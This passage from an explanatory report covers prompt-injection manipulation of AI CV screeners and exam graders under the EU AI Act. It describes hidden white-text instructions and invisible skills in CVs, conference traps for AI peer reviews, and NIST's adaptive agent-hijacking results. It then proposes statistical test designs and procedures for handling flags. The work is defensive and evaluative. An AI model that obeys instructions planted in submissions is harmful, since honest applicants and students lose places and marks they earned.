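A human reviewer is therefore very unlikely to use the right pair by accident. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001, and someone checked every flagged review by hand. Software that estimates whether a text is AI-written is much less reliable. Wang and colleagues describe a detector that gave 28.2% of 969 NeurIPS submissions its maximum AI score when run on whole documents. When run on the same submissions in 100-word pieces, it rated only 12.7% as AI-written with high confidence.

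The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, belonging to 398 of the reviewers. The other reviewers had no active submission that depended on their reviewing. ICML also deleted every review by 51 people who had used AI for more than half of theirs. The rejections also affected co-authors, including any who had reviewed honestly or not reviewed at all.

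The 795 reviews were about 1% of all ICML reviews, but the rate among reviewers who had promised not to use AI must have been higher, because the organisers acted only on reviews under Policy A, which required that promise. The trap missed some cases. It worked more than 80% of the time on most models in tests before the deadline, and reviewers could have read about it and removed the text during almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues say it may have caught only the most careless.

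NeurIPS set a similar trap later in 2026, and it caused confusion. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, converted a paper to a Word file, found the hidden instructions and rejected the paper because he thought its authors had added them. He changed his mind after finding hidden prompts in a second paper, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). When human reviewers asked about the prompts, the organisers told them not to penalise the authors, but others may not have asked. Auer also objected that such traps treat human reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, reported overwhelming support from researchers tired of reviews copied from AI.

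The same confusion could arise in schools where teachers hide text in questions to catch students who use chatbots. A student who copies the question into the answer file may copy the hidden text too. A guard model could then flag the answer as manipulated, although the teacher wrote the text and the student never saw it.

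## How to build a test for manipulation

The AI Act requires providers to test graders and screeners before release, but neither the Act nor any published standard explains how to test them for manipulation. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, which turns the Act into a list of checks, doesn't explain this either. Its only method for assessing robustness to attacks is to examine whether the provider conducts adversarial testing. A provider could pass that check by trying one crude command on ten CVs.

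A more useful test could have seven steps:

1. State what the attacker knows and controls.
2. Test the whole product, from file upload to final decision.
3. Choose several families of attack, including data injection.
4. Run paired tests.
5. Add a placebo, meaning harmless text inserted in the same way.
6. Compare the results with thresholds set before the first run.
7. Report everything, including runs that failed.

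These steps are a proposal, and no law or standard prescribes them. They mostly combine methods that researchers have used separately. Conference organisers could also use them to test an AI peer reviewer, although the Act probably doesn't require that.

### The attacker and the product

A test result applies only to the kind of attacker the test simulates. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who has not seen the questions. That is realistic for an exam, but a student doing coursework may have the question for weeks and can try different wordings on a chatbot at home. An applicant can send different versions of a CV to 50 employers that use the same screener and see which version gets interviews.

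Attackers also differ in how much of the submission they control. A student who types into a plain text box can't hide instructions in white text, while an applicant who uploads a PDF controls its fonts, layers, images and metadata. The provider should list everything from the applicant that reaches the model, including the file name and any form fields the software copies into the prompt.

Testers should then upload real files to the finished product, which most published experiments did not do. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) describes five layers where a defence can act: the input form, the input filter, the model, the output filter, and the people or software that use the result. If testers save the extracted text, the model's output and the final score, they can see which layer stopped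 a manipulation. This matters when the provider changes the model, because a hidden skill that only the old model ignored might affect the new one, while one that disappears during text extraction can't.

A filter's detection rate can't replace this test, because a manipulation that gets past the filter may still have no effect on the grader. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt injection detectors, therefore also ran its attacks through live models to see which injected instructions the models followed.

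The last check is often a human. Testers could give recruiters a batch of screener results that includes some manipulated CVs, without telling them which, and count how many of those applicants the recruiters would interview. This is expensive, so the sample will be smaller. The provider should report results with and without the recruiters, because otherwise it could excuse a weak screener by pointing to human oversight that nobody has tested.

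Article 9(7) allows providers to test in real-world conditions, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. This is usually a bad idea for manipulation tests, because a fake applicant who gets onto a real shortlist takes someone's place. Providers can avoid this by running invented applicants through a separate copy of the product.

### Which attacks to include

A provider that used only a published benchmark would probably miss hidden skills, the most common manipulation of CVs. A reasonable test set for a screener would include direct orders, false claims about the employer's rules, hidden skills, invented jobs and plain praise. A test set for a grader also needs forged marking examples. Testers should place each kind of text in several parts of the file, both visibly and invisibly where that makes sense.

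Testing for skills listed in invisible text needs a slightly different design, because a CV may leave out a skill that the applicant has. Testers can invent applicants who lack a particular skill and prepare three versions of each CV: one without the skill, one that lists it visibly, and one that lists it in invisible text. The visible version will probably score higher than the one without the skill, and a screener can't be expected to know that the claim is false. The version with invisible text should score the same as the version without the skill.

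The provider should report results for each family of attack separately, because an average can hide large differences. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), NIST, the US government's standards agency, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Hidden instructions made the model perform five harmful tasks 57% of the time on average, but the rate and the potential damage varied widely between tasks.

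An average can also give rare attacks too much weight. Suppose hidden skills succeed 20% of the time and direct orders 2%. The simple average is 11%. But if nine in ten manipulators hide skills, the success rate among people who actually manipulate is much higher:

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%

### Four measures

Let *sᵢ* be the score of submission *i* without manipulation and *sᵢ′* its score with it. There are *n* submissions, and the maximum score is *M*. The attack success rate is the share of scores that rise:

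ASR = (1/n) Σ 1[sᵢ′ > sᵢ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The score gain is the average rise as a share of the maximum:

Score gain = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ′ − sᵢ)/M

Li and colleagues scale the gain in this way so that they can compare questions with different numbers of marks. For a ranking, Baxi and colleagues subtract the new place from the old one. If *rᵢ* and *rᵢ′* are the places without and with manipulation, and first place is 1, then:

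Rank gain = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − rᵢ′)

The crossing rate is the share of submissions that would have failed but pass because of the manipulation. If *F* is the set of submissions that fail without manipulation, |*F*| is their number and *c* is the pass mark, then:

Crossing rate = (1/|F|) Σ 1[sᵢ′ ≥ c], summed over the submissions in F

For a shortlist with *K* places, *F* contains the applicants ranked below place *K*, and the condition becomes *rᵢ′* ≤ *K*.

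The crossing rate matters most to the people assessed, because it counts changed decisions. Consider two screeners that score applicants out of 100. Manipulation adds 2 points to every CV on the first screener, while on the second it adds 20 points to one CV in ten and nothing to the rest. The average gain is 2 points on both, but the attack success rate is 100% on the first and 10% on the second. Suppose that 4% of the applicants below the shortlist line are within 2 points of it, and half are within 20 points. The crossing rate is then 4% on the first screener and 5% on the second (half of 10%). The second screener looks ten times safer by attack success rate, but honest applicants are slightly worse off with it because more manipulated CVs cross the line.

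The crossing rate depends on where the line is, and the provider of a screener doesn't know how many people each employer will interview. Exam marks can also matter well above the pass mark, for example when universities use them for admission. Providers can deal with both problems by reporting crossing rates for several shortlist lengths or, for exams, for every grade boundary.

The other three measures are still useful for finding weaknesses. A steady gain of 2 points is a warning even if nobody in the test crossed a decision threshold. Baxi and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny of candidates near such thresholds, although they measured only ranks in their experiment and did not model shortlists or the effect on displaced candidates.

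### Random variation

To measure how often scores rise by chance, testers run the unchanged scripts a second time. If 12% of them score higher on the second run and 20% score higher under attack, the excess is:

20% − 12% = 8 percentage points

*Confidently Wrong* made a similar correction. It ran its target models on harmless documents, counted how often they showed the attacker's desired behaviour anyway, and subtracted that rate.

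The excess of 8 points slightly understates the share of scripts on which the attack worked, because the subtraction removes scripts that the attack raised but that would have scored higher by chance anyway. If the attack works independently of the random variation, the share is 0.08 / 0.88, or about 9%. With 100 scripts, the margin of error on the excess is roughly 10 points either way, so an excess of 8 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 scripts, the margin is about 3 points.

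Rankings can vary even more. If a screener orders ten equal applicants at random, any one of them has a 45% chance of placing higher on a second run, so a reported success rate of 45% would be no evidence that the manipulation worked.

Averaging several runs, as Li and colleagues did, makes score gains more precise, but it can inflate the success rate. Two single marks on a 3-point question are often equal, but two averages of five marks rarely are, so averaging makes more scripts appear to rise by chance. Testers should calculate success and crossing rates from single runs, since real students usually get only one, or decide beforehand how large a rise must be to count. *Decision Hijacking* (2026), which tested a model called Jev that chooses from fixed options, registered such a minimum effect for its main comparisons.

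The crossing rate can overstate an attack's effect when a script's result varies between runs. Suppose a script has an even chance of passing on any run. If testers select it because it failed the first time, it still has an even chance of passing the second time, even without manipulation. Testers who compare the first run with the manipulated run would wrongly attribute this improvement to the attack. They can avoid this mistake by using the first run only to select the failing scripts, then comparing the manipulated run with a new run of the unchanged scripts.

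Another solution is to include scripts of every quality and count changes in both directions. Suppose that, of 200 scripts, 14 fail without the manipulation and pass with it, while 4 do the opposite. The pass rate rises by (14 − 4) / 200, or 5 percentage points. If the manipulation made no difference, each of the 18 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which *ASPI* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, used for its paired results.

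Testers should also alternate between manipulated and unchanged submissions. If they run all the unchanged scripts on Monday and all the manipulated ones on Friday, an update to the model on Wednesday could look like an effect of the attack. *Decision Hijacking* mixed its repeated runs this way and treated any unexpected model version as a failure.

### The placebo

Adding text to a submission can change its score even if the text has nothing to do with assessment, because it makes the submission longer and may separate the answer from the marking criteria. Testers can measure this effect with a placebo. For example, they could insert a paragraph about the history of a railway station, with the same length, position and type colour as the attack text.

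Suppose 12% of scripts score higher on an unchanged second run, 15% with the placebo and 20% with the attack. Adding any text then accounts for 3 of the 8 extra percentage points, and the content of the attack accounts for the other 5. The placebo's 3 points are also grading errors, because a student who gains marks from a hidden paragraph about a railway station hasn't earned them. The distinction mainly helps the provider choose a remedy. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the answer could reduce the 5 points but would probably do little about the other 3.

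The placebo needs to be invisible or in a place that doesn't count towards the mark, such as a page footer, because an examiner would be right to mark down an essay with a visible paragraph about a railway station in the middle. For hidden skills, a suitable placebo is an equally long invisible list of words that are irrelevant to the job.

### How many trials are enough

If no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in 299 independent trials is (1 − *p*)²⁹⁹. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

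(1 − p)²⁹⁹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/299) ≈ 1.0%

The provider can then be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

Other methods give somewhat different bounds. *Learning to Inject*, from February 2026, reports two attacks that never succeeded in 144 trials against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gives an interval for the success rate that reaches 2.60%. The calculation above would give about 2.1% for the same data, because it sets only an upper limit on the rate, while the study used a two-sided interval. A provider should name its method before the test so that it can't pick the more flattering one afterwards.

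A test that allows no successes can fail a grader that meets the limit. If manipulation succeeds against a grader 0.5% of the time, the grader is well within a limit of 1%, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a success. To allow for one success and still show a rate below 1%, the provider needs 473 trials. It also has to fix the number of trials in advance, because otherwise it could keep adding trials and stop when the result happened to look good.

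The calculation works only for outcomes that random variation almost never produces, such as a blank answer getting full marks. If 12% of scripts score higher on a second run without any manipulation, some scores will rise in 299 trials even if the manipulation has no effect. The provider then has to estimate how far manipulation raises the rate above 12%, with a confidence interval for that difference.

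### Why 299 scripts are not 299 attacks

If a tester adds the same sentence to 299 scripts and no mark rises, the test has shown that the grader resists that sentence, but very little about the next one a student might try. The 299 results are not independent, because a grader that ignores the sentence in the first script will probably ignore it in most of the others.

Statisticians estimate the effect of such repetition with a formula for the effective number of trials:

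n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number of scripts that share each attack text, and ρ measures how similar the results for the same text are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, testing one text on 299 scripts is worth about two independent trials. If the tester instead writes 23 texts and adds each to 13 different scripts, the 299 trials are worth about 43 independent ones. If no attack succeeds, the upper bound is then roughly 7%, not 1%. To support a claim of 1%, the provider needs many more attack texts, because running the same ones on more scripts will barely help.

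Scripts can also resemble one another, for instance when they all answer the same question. *Decision Hijacking* allowed for both kinds of similarity by recalculating its results on 10,000 random resamples of the data. It resampled the attackers' goals and the users' situations separately and kept each pair of compared results together.

According to NIST, which published it, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the test contains only some of the questions it could have contained. Likewise, a success rate for 23 attack texts is more certain than one for all the texts students might write.

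Even the wider figure has limits, because students copy whichever attack worked for someone else instead of choosing at random from the population the tester sampled. The attack they copy may be one nobody had thought of when the provider ran the test. No confidence interval accounts for this, which is a reason to keep testing after release.

### Setting the threshold

One way to choose the limit that Article 9 requires is to work out how many people would be affected. Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs through a screener, 1% of them manipulate their CVs, and 15% of those get onto the shortlist as a result:

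10,000 × 0.01 × 0.15 = 15

If the number of places is fixed, the 15 people who gain places through manipulation push out 15 others who had only just qualified. All 15 of those pushed out could be honest applicants, though some may also have manipulated their CVs. Fifteen places are 7.5% of a shortlist of 200.

The calculation also works backwards. If *N* people apply, a share *m* of them manipulate, and *D* is the largest number of lost places the employer will accept, the limit on the success rate is:

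τ = D / (N × m)

An employer willing to lose only one place to manipulators among 10,000 applicants needs a limit of 1%, far stricter than 15%. The weakest assumption in this calculation is the value of *m*. If a trick spreads on social media and 10% of applicants use it, a success rate of 15% would give manipulators 150 of the 200 places. The success rate would probably fall before then because manipulators would compete with each other, but a provider shouldn't base its limit on the assumption that few people will cheat.

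The provider should also decide how to treat uncertainty in the measured rate. A measured rate of 0.8% with an upper bound of 2% doesn't show that the true rate is below 1%, so a sound rule is to pass the system only if the upper bound is below the limit. This rule also gives providers a reason to run larger tests, since a small test has a high upper bound even if it records no failures.

After a failed test, the provider needs new attack texts for the next one, because it may have fixed only the cases it saw. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an inadequate grader will pass by chance. If such a grader has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. An authority should therefore look at all the test reports in the technical file before it relies on the last one.

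### Who should decide what is appropriate

Statistics cannot settle whether 15 lost places are acceptable. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that choosing an acceptance threshold means deciding how much harm to tolerate. They expect harmonised standards to focus on procedure and leave such choices to providers and, in the end, to the authorities that enforce the Act. They think the high-risk uses are too varied for uniform thresholds.

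That argument is convincing against a single numerical limit for every high-risk system, but weaker against a limit for one particular use. Thousands of students may take the same national exam, with the same marking scale and consequences, so an exam authority could set one limit for every grader used in it. Tamponi and colleagues' proposal for standards in particular fields would allow this. Hiring is harder to standardise, because one employer may shortlist half its applicants and another only one in a hundred.

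Providers have to propose a limit, but they don't suffer when an honest applicant loses a place. Employers and schools know how many places there are and what is at stake, so they should be able to see the test results and demand a stricter limit. The people assessed have the most to lose but no formal vote, so a school could at least consult students before it adopts a limit, and an employer could consult its works council. An authority should be able to overrule all of them if the limit is too lax.

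Testers could also use humans as a guide, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that this raises the question of whether to use the average human or the best. The choice hardly matters for invisible text, because a teacher who reads the printed page can't be influenced by words that aren't visible on it, so the manipulation's success rate on humans is zero. For visible praise, testers could give the same pairs of CVs to human recruiters and measure how much the praise helps. If it raises a human's rating by 2 points and the screener's by 10, the provider can't dismiss the effect as ordinary persuasion.

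### Attackers who adapt

A defence may stop every attack in a fixed collection and still fail against an attacker who studies the defence. In NIST's tests, the strongest existing attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Testers then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for that model, and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in settings they were not designed for.

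A provider can organise its own test in the same way. It describes the defences to a team of attackers, gives them a fixed amount of time and a set of practice submissions, and lets them change their attacks after each failure. The team then hands over its final attacks, and other testers run them on submissions the team has never seen. The provider can report the result without publishing the attack texts, but the team's time limit is part of the result, because a grader that withstands an afternoon of attacks may not withstand a month of them.

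Repeated attempts need separate figures. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 25 succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁵ ≈ 40%

Attempts are rarely independent, so testers have to measure success over repeated attempts directly. When NIST repeated each of its attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance, almost every attack would have succeeded at least once, so some tasks must have been much harder to trigger than others. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on web pages, counts an adaptive attack as successful if any attempt works, and reports success on the first attempt separately. The first-attempt rate suits a final exam, which a student takes once, while the any-attempt rate is more relevant to a practice platform that lets students resubmit as often as they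 like.

### Several manipulators at once

Manipulators in a ranking compete with one another, so Baxi and colleagues warn that testing attacks in isolation can give badly misleading results. They recommend testing several attackers together and paying particular attention to cases where only a few manipulate.

Only about 1% of real applicants manipulate, so a realistic test needs pools of at least 100. Larger shares of manipulators are still worth testing in case a trick becomes popular. The manipulators should sometimes be the weakest applicants and sometimes the strongest, since a strong applicant who moves from third to first doesn't change who gets an interview if 20 applicants are interviewed.

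The most important figure in these tests is the number of honest applicants who drop off the shortlist. Testers can find it by comparing the shortlists from the same pool with and without the manipulations. They again need a second unchanged run, because a few applicants near the cutoff will change places by chance. Running large pools many times is expensive. Baxi and colleagues used 100 rounds for single manipulations but only 30 for several at once, and acknowledge that this made rare outcomes harder to measure.

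### Languages and file types

A grader that ignores an instruction in English may follow the same instruction in Estonian. The test should therefore cover every language in which the provider offers the product, and submissions that mix languages, such as a German CV with an English sentence hidden in it. It should also cover every file type the upload form accepts. A Word file, a PDF and a photograph of a handwritten page go through different extraction software, and one program may keep text that another drops.

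Testing every combination in full is rarely possible. Five languages, four file types, four families of attack and two positions make 160 combinations, and 299 trials of each would require 47,840 pairs. The provider could run the full test on the most common combinations and a smaller one on the rest, then expand it wherever the smaller test finds a weakness. It should report the results by language even if the samples are small. A grader with a low overall crossing rate could still be easy to manipulate in one language, which would disadvantage students who write in other languages if they compete for the same places.

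### Checking what the defences do to honest people

A grader that gives everyone zero is impossible to manipulate upwards, so a test of the defences also has to include honest submissions. When Li and colleagues checked how their warnings affected honest answers, they averaged the absolute differences between the marks:

Score difference = (1/n) Σ |sᵢ(with defence) − sᵢ(without defence)|

Even an average difference as small as theirs, below 1% of the scale, can hide serious harm. If the defence cuts one student in 100 from full marks to zero and doesn't change the other 99 scores, the average difference is only 1%. Random variation also raises the average, because rises and falls both count as differences. Providers should report how many honest people cross the pass mark or cutoff in either direction, and compare that with how many cross it when the system is run again without any changes.

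The honest submissions should include some that a filter is likely to mistake for attacks. For example, a computer science student may write an exam answer about prompt injection, and a security engineer may list it among their skills. The test should also include files that contain invisible text by accident. A wrong flag may also lead to an accusation of cheating, and scores don't measure that harm.

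Counting decisions makes it easier to compare the benefits and harms of a defence. Suppose a filter stops all 15 successful manipulations in the earlier example but wrongly removes 0.5% of the 9,900 honest applicants, or about 50 people. Only about one of them would have made the 200-person shortlist, so the filter is clearly worthwhile when measured in interviews. In an exam, all 50 would lose marks they had earned, so the same error rate might be unacceptable.

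### What to report

The report should give the raw counts behind every percentage, the number of different attack texts, the rate of random rises and the confidence intervals. It should also explain how the provider counted runs that produced no valid score. Suppose a grader receives 300 manipulated scripts, fails to mark 60 and raises the marks of 24. The manipulation succeeded on 8% of all the scripts, but on 10% of those the grader marked. *BrowseSafe++* leaves failed and malformed responses out of its detection figures, except where it explicitly counts refusals as detections. Including or excluding failed runs is defensible if the provider decides before the test and reports the number of failures.

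Providers should report results separately for each kind of attack rather than combine them into one robustness score. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that combined measures hide the choices behind them, such as how much weight a false alarm gets compared with a missed attack. Article 9(5), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to the remaining risk from each hazard as well as the overall risk, and separate results make the risk from each hazard easier to judge.

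The table lists the provision that each test would help a provider show it complies with. Passing these tests would not create a presumption of conformity, and an authority could still find the limits too generous or the attacks too weak.

| Test | What a good result would show | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Written account of what attackers know and control | The provider has identified foreseeable risks | Article 9(2) |
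| Second run of unchanged submissions | Scores are consistent | Article 15(1) |
| Placebo text | Irrelevant additions don't change the result | Article 15(1) and (4) |
| Paired test with instructions | The system resists inputs designed to make it err | Article 15(5), or 15(4) if applicants are not unauthorised third parties |
| Paired test with hidden skills | Invisible claims don't count towards the score | Article 15(1) and (5) |
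| Crossing rate compared with a limit set in advance | The remaining risk is within the provider's limit | Article 9(5) and (8) |
| Adaptive attackers | Defences work against people who know about them | Article 15(5); Recital 74 on the state of the art |
| Several manipulators in one pool | Honest applicants keep their places | Article 9, on risks to fundamental rights |
| Languages and file types | Results hold for the people and files the system will assess | Article 10(3) and (4); Annex IV |
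| Honest submissions with and without defences | Defences don't make the system less accurate | Articles 9(4) and 15(1) |
| Recruiters or teachers reviewing the output | Human oversight catches manipulation | Article 14 |
| Repeat test after a change of model | The system still performs as it did before | Articles 9 and 15(1) |
| Full report with versions, dates and failed runs | Authorities and deployers can check the claims | Articles 11 and 13; Annex IV |

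## Handling suspected manipulation once the system is in use

A screener or grader that has passed a good test will still receive manipulated submissions, and its detector will sometimes flag innocent ones. The employer or school then has to decide how to treat the applicant or student, often with a deadline approaching. The AI Act gives both employers and schools duties at this stage, but it doesn't prescribe a procedure for handling a flag.

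### From alert to outcome

Suppose an employer is hiring a payroll accountant, and its detector finds a line of white text listing eight accounting programs at the bottom of a CV. The screener has scored the CV 81 out of 100, and applicants need 75 for an interview.

The employer should first put the application on hold, without rejecting the applicant or relying on the score of 81. It should save the original file, the extracted text and the version of the model that scored the application. The hold has to end before the shortlist closes, or it amounts to a rejection.

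A recruiter then reads the CV as it appears on the page alongside the extracted text, preferably without seeing the score. In this case, six of the eight programs also appear in the visible work history, and the other two appear only in white text.

Next, the screener scores a copy without the white text, using the same model and settings. Scores vary between runs, so the employer runs both versions several times. If the clean copy averages 79, the applicant qualifies for an interview anyway. If it averages 68, the applicant qualified only because of the hidden text. The comparison doesn't show who added the text or why. It can also be unfair if the removed text belonged on the page, such as when a file converter turned part of someone's work history white. In that case, the employer should ask for a new file.

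Before deciding against the applicant, the employer shows them the passage and asks for an explanation. A list of programs could easily be left over from an earlier draft. But Zhang and colleagues found that about 60% of hidden instructions in résumés combined several techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its task and then recommending the applicant. No file converter produces such a combination by accident, although someone else, such as a CV-writing service, may have added it.

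An employer needs less evidence to correct a score than to punish the applicant. It can use the clean score once it knows the extra text was not meant to be visible in the CV, whoever is to blame. To reject the applicant for cheating, it needs good reason to believe they hid the text deliberately, and it needs a rule against doing so that applicants could have read beforehand. A school can likewise award the clean mark and leave any punishment to its usual disciplinary procedure.

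Finally, the employer records the flagged passage, both sets of scores, the applicant's explanation, and who decided what and why. Roy and colleagues recommend keeping the evidence, the assessment, any authorised exception and the decision separate. If a manager waives a requirement for the accountant, the record should show that it was waived, not that the accountant met it.

### Why half the flags can be wrong

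This procedure takes time, so an employer may be tempted to reject everyone the detector flags. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1% of them manipulate their CVs. The detector catches 94% of the manipulators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| Honest applicants | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

More than half of the 193 flagged applicants are honest, because there are 99 honest applicants for every manipulator. If *p* is the share of applicants who manipulate, *s* the share of manipulators the detector catches and *w* the share of honest people it wrongly flags, the probability that a flag is correct is:

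sp / (sp + w(1 − p)) = 94 / (94 + 99) ≈ 49%

If 10% of applicants attempted manipulation, the same detector would flag 940 manipulators and 90 honest people, and 91% of its flags would be correct. An employer can therefore infer little about any particular flag from a supplier's claim that a detector is "94% accurate".

The 1% in the example is realistic. In data from hireEZ's matching product, Zhang and colleagues flagged 1.23% of résumés from Europe. Their detector wrongly flagged roughly 0.18% of honest résumés, or about 18 out of 9,900, which is fewer than the detector in the example. The rate could be quite different for an employer that receives other kinds of files.

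Opening the flagged files helps, but it doesn't remove every error. If recruiters clear 90 of the 99 honest applicants and confirm 90 of the 94 manipulators, one in 11 of the remaining accusations is still false, and the nine people wrongly accused need a chance to explain.

The employer also has to consider the six manipulators the detector missed. Checking 300 randomly chosen unflagged CVs would give it only about a 17% chance of finding even one. That time is better spent opening the file of everyone on the shortlist, where a successful manipulation does the most harm.

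### How innocent hidden text gets into a file

Many files contain hidden text for ordinary reasons. A CV template may include leftover sample text. It may also have white text on a dark sidebar, and if a converter drops the dark background, the applicant's real skills become white text on a white background.

Scanned documents often contain an invisible layer of text. Scanning software recognises the words in the image and places them behind or over it, so people can search and copy them. The layer should match the visible page, apart from recognition errors. A filter that deleted all invisible text would leave the grader or screener with nothing to read.

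Accessibility text is invisible by design. Authors attach descriptions to photographs, charts and logos for screen readers, the programs that read documents aloud to blind people. A description such as "bar chart of sales by year" is meant for software, but it isn't addressed to the hiring screener. A portrait whose description lists 40 programming skills is much more suspicious. The detector therefore has to check what the text says and what it is attached to, as well as whether it is visible.

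Automatic rejection is hard to defend when so many flags have innocent explanations. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, and its recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Even where the GDPR permits such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, people can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

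Automatic rejection can also discriminate against disabled applicants, who may lose interviews more often than others if accessibility text triggers the detector. EU employment law prohibits such indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it, which would be difficult when a recruiter could clear most of these flags by opening the file.

### Whether people correct the machine or follow it

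Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable those people to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. A screener that shows the page next to the extracted text, with any invisible words highlighted, lets the recruiter check far more than one that shows only a score.

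Experiments in hiring suggest that people often follow a machine's advice. In a 2025 study cited by Roy and colleagues, Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between candidates for 16 occupations. The participants received recommendations from simulated AI systems, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, they chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. But the candidates' qualifications were comparable, so following the AI had little downside. Participants might have resisted more if it had recommended someone clearly unsuitable.

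A better system can make people less careful. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 study, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 recruiters assessed 44 job applications with AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than recruiters with the worse one. This is worrying because perhaps one CV in a hundred is manipulated, and a recruiter who has seen 99 sensible scores has little reason to doubt the next one.

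Neither experiment involved hidden text, so they don't show how often recruiters would miss it. Roy and colleagues write that human reviewers need access to the source evidence, a defined task and the authority to act on discrepancies. Asking a reviewer to find each mandatory qualification on the visible page defines the task in a way that asking them to approve a ranking does not. Roy and colleagues add that nobody has yet established whether better records help reviewers catch a screener's errors.

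Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act puts too much of the responsibility on providers, although a system's design and the context of its use both cause automation bias. They also consider the duty to enable awareness hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning on every screen, but it can't control how much time the employer gives its recruiters, and a recruiter who has seven seconds per CV can't review it properly even with a warning.

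### What employers and schools must do

*Article 26*, reproduced on a European Commission page, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that lets a trainee review flags but not overrule the screener would not meet this standard.

Deployers must also monitor the system and pass relevant information to the provider. An employer need not stop using a screener because the filter caught one hidden instruction. But if re-assessing applications without the hidden text shows that such text regularly gets people onto the shortlist, the employer probably has reason to consider the system a risk to fundamental rights. The employer must then suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces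 product rules).

Deployers must keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for an exam appeal or a discrimination claim, so a school or employer should keep the records of a disputed case until the dispute ends, as far as data protection law allows. It also needs to check what the logs contain, because a log of only the time, the model and the score won't show what hidden text the model received. If the logs are on the provider's servers, the contract should guarantee the deployer access to them.

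Organisations that use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people, including applicants and students. Employers must also inform existing workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace. The Act doesn't require these notices to mention hidden text, but they are a convenient place to state the rule against it and explain how to report problems with a file. Public authorities must also check that the system is in the EU database, and may not use it if it isn't.

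Under Article 27, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty covers state schools and probably many private ones, but usually not a private company hiring its own staff. The assessment must describe who may suffer harm, how humans will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. A school could use the assessment to set out its procedure for flagged answers before the first exam. Since the 2026 amendments, organisations have been able to refer to relevant parts of their data protection assessment instead of repeating them.

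### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

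A useful explanation for the accountant would identify the white text, give the scores with and without it, and state what the recruiter concluded. It could leave out the detector's exact settings, since revealing them would help others evade detection.

Someone has to check the model's reasons against the résumé before the employer sends them to a rejected applicant. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from each résumé, the models detected between 26% (MiniMax-M3) and 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the removals. An applicant could therefore receive a fluent explanation that is wrong about their qualifications.

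This right does little for an honest applicant who lost a place on the shortlist to someone with a manipulated CV. The applicant can ask about their own rejection, but the employer may not know about the manipulation, and privacy law may prevent it from discussing another person's application.

### When the model changes

Earlier test results may no longer apply after a provider changes the model. In Roy and colleagues' tests, datamarking failed on Nemotron. A provider that relied on datamarking and switched from MiniMax to Nemotron could therefore lose most of its protection without the recruiter seeing any change.

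The same score can also mean different things from different models. Roy and colleagues calculated the cutoff score that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions, which was 53 out of 100 for MiniMax and 73 for DeepSeek. An employer that switched between them and kept the same cutoff could interview quite different people, even if nobody had manipulated anything.

Replacing the model is a substantial modification if it affects compliance, and requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider planned for the change in the original assessment. The provider could do so, for example, by documenting that a replacement model must pass the same tests with the same limits. A plan only to use "the latest model" would probably not be enough, because nobody could have assessed that model beforehand. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues argue that further training of a model also requires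 new evidence that its defences work.

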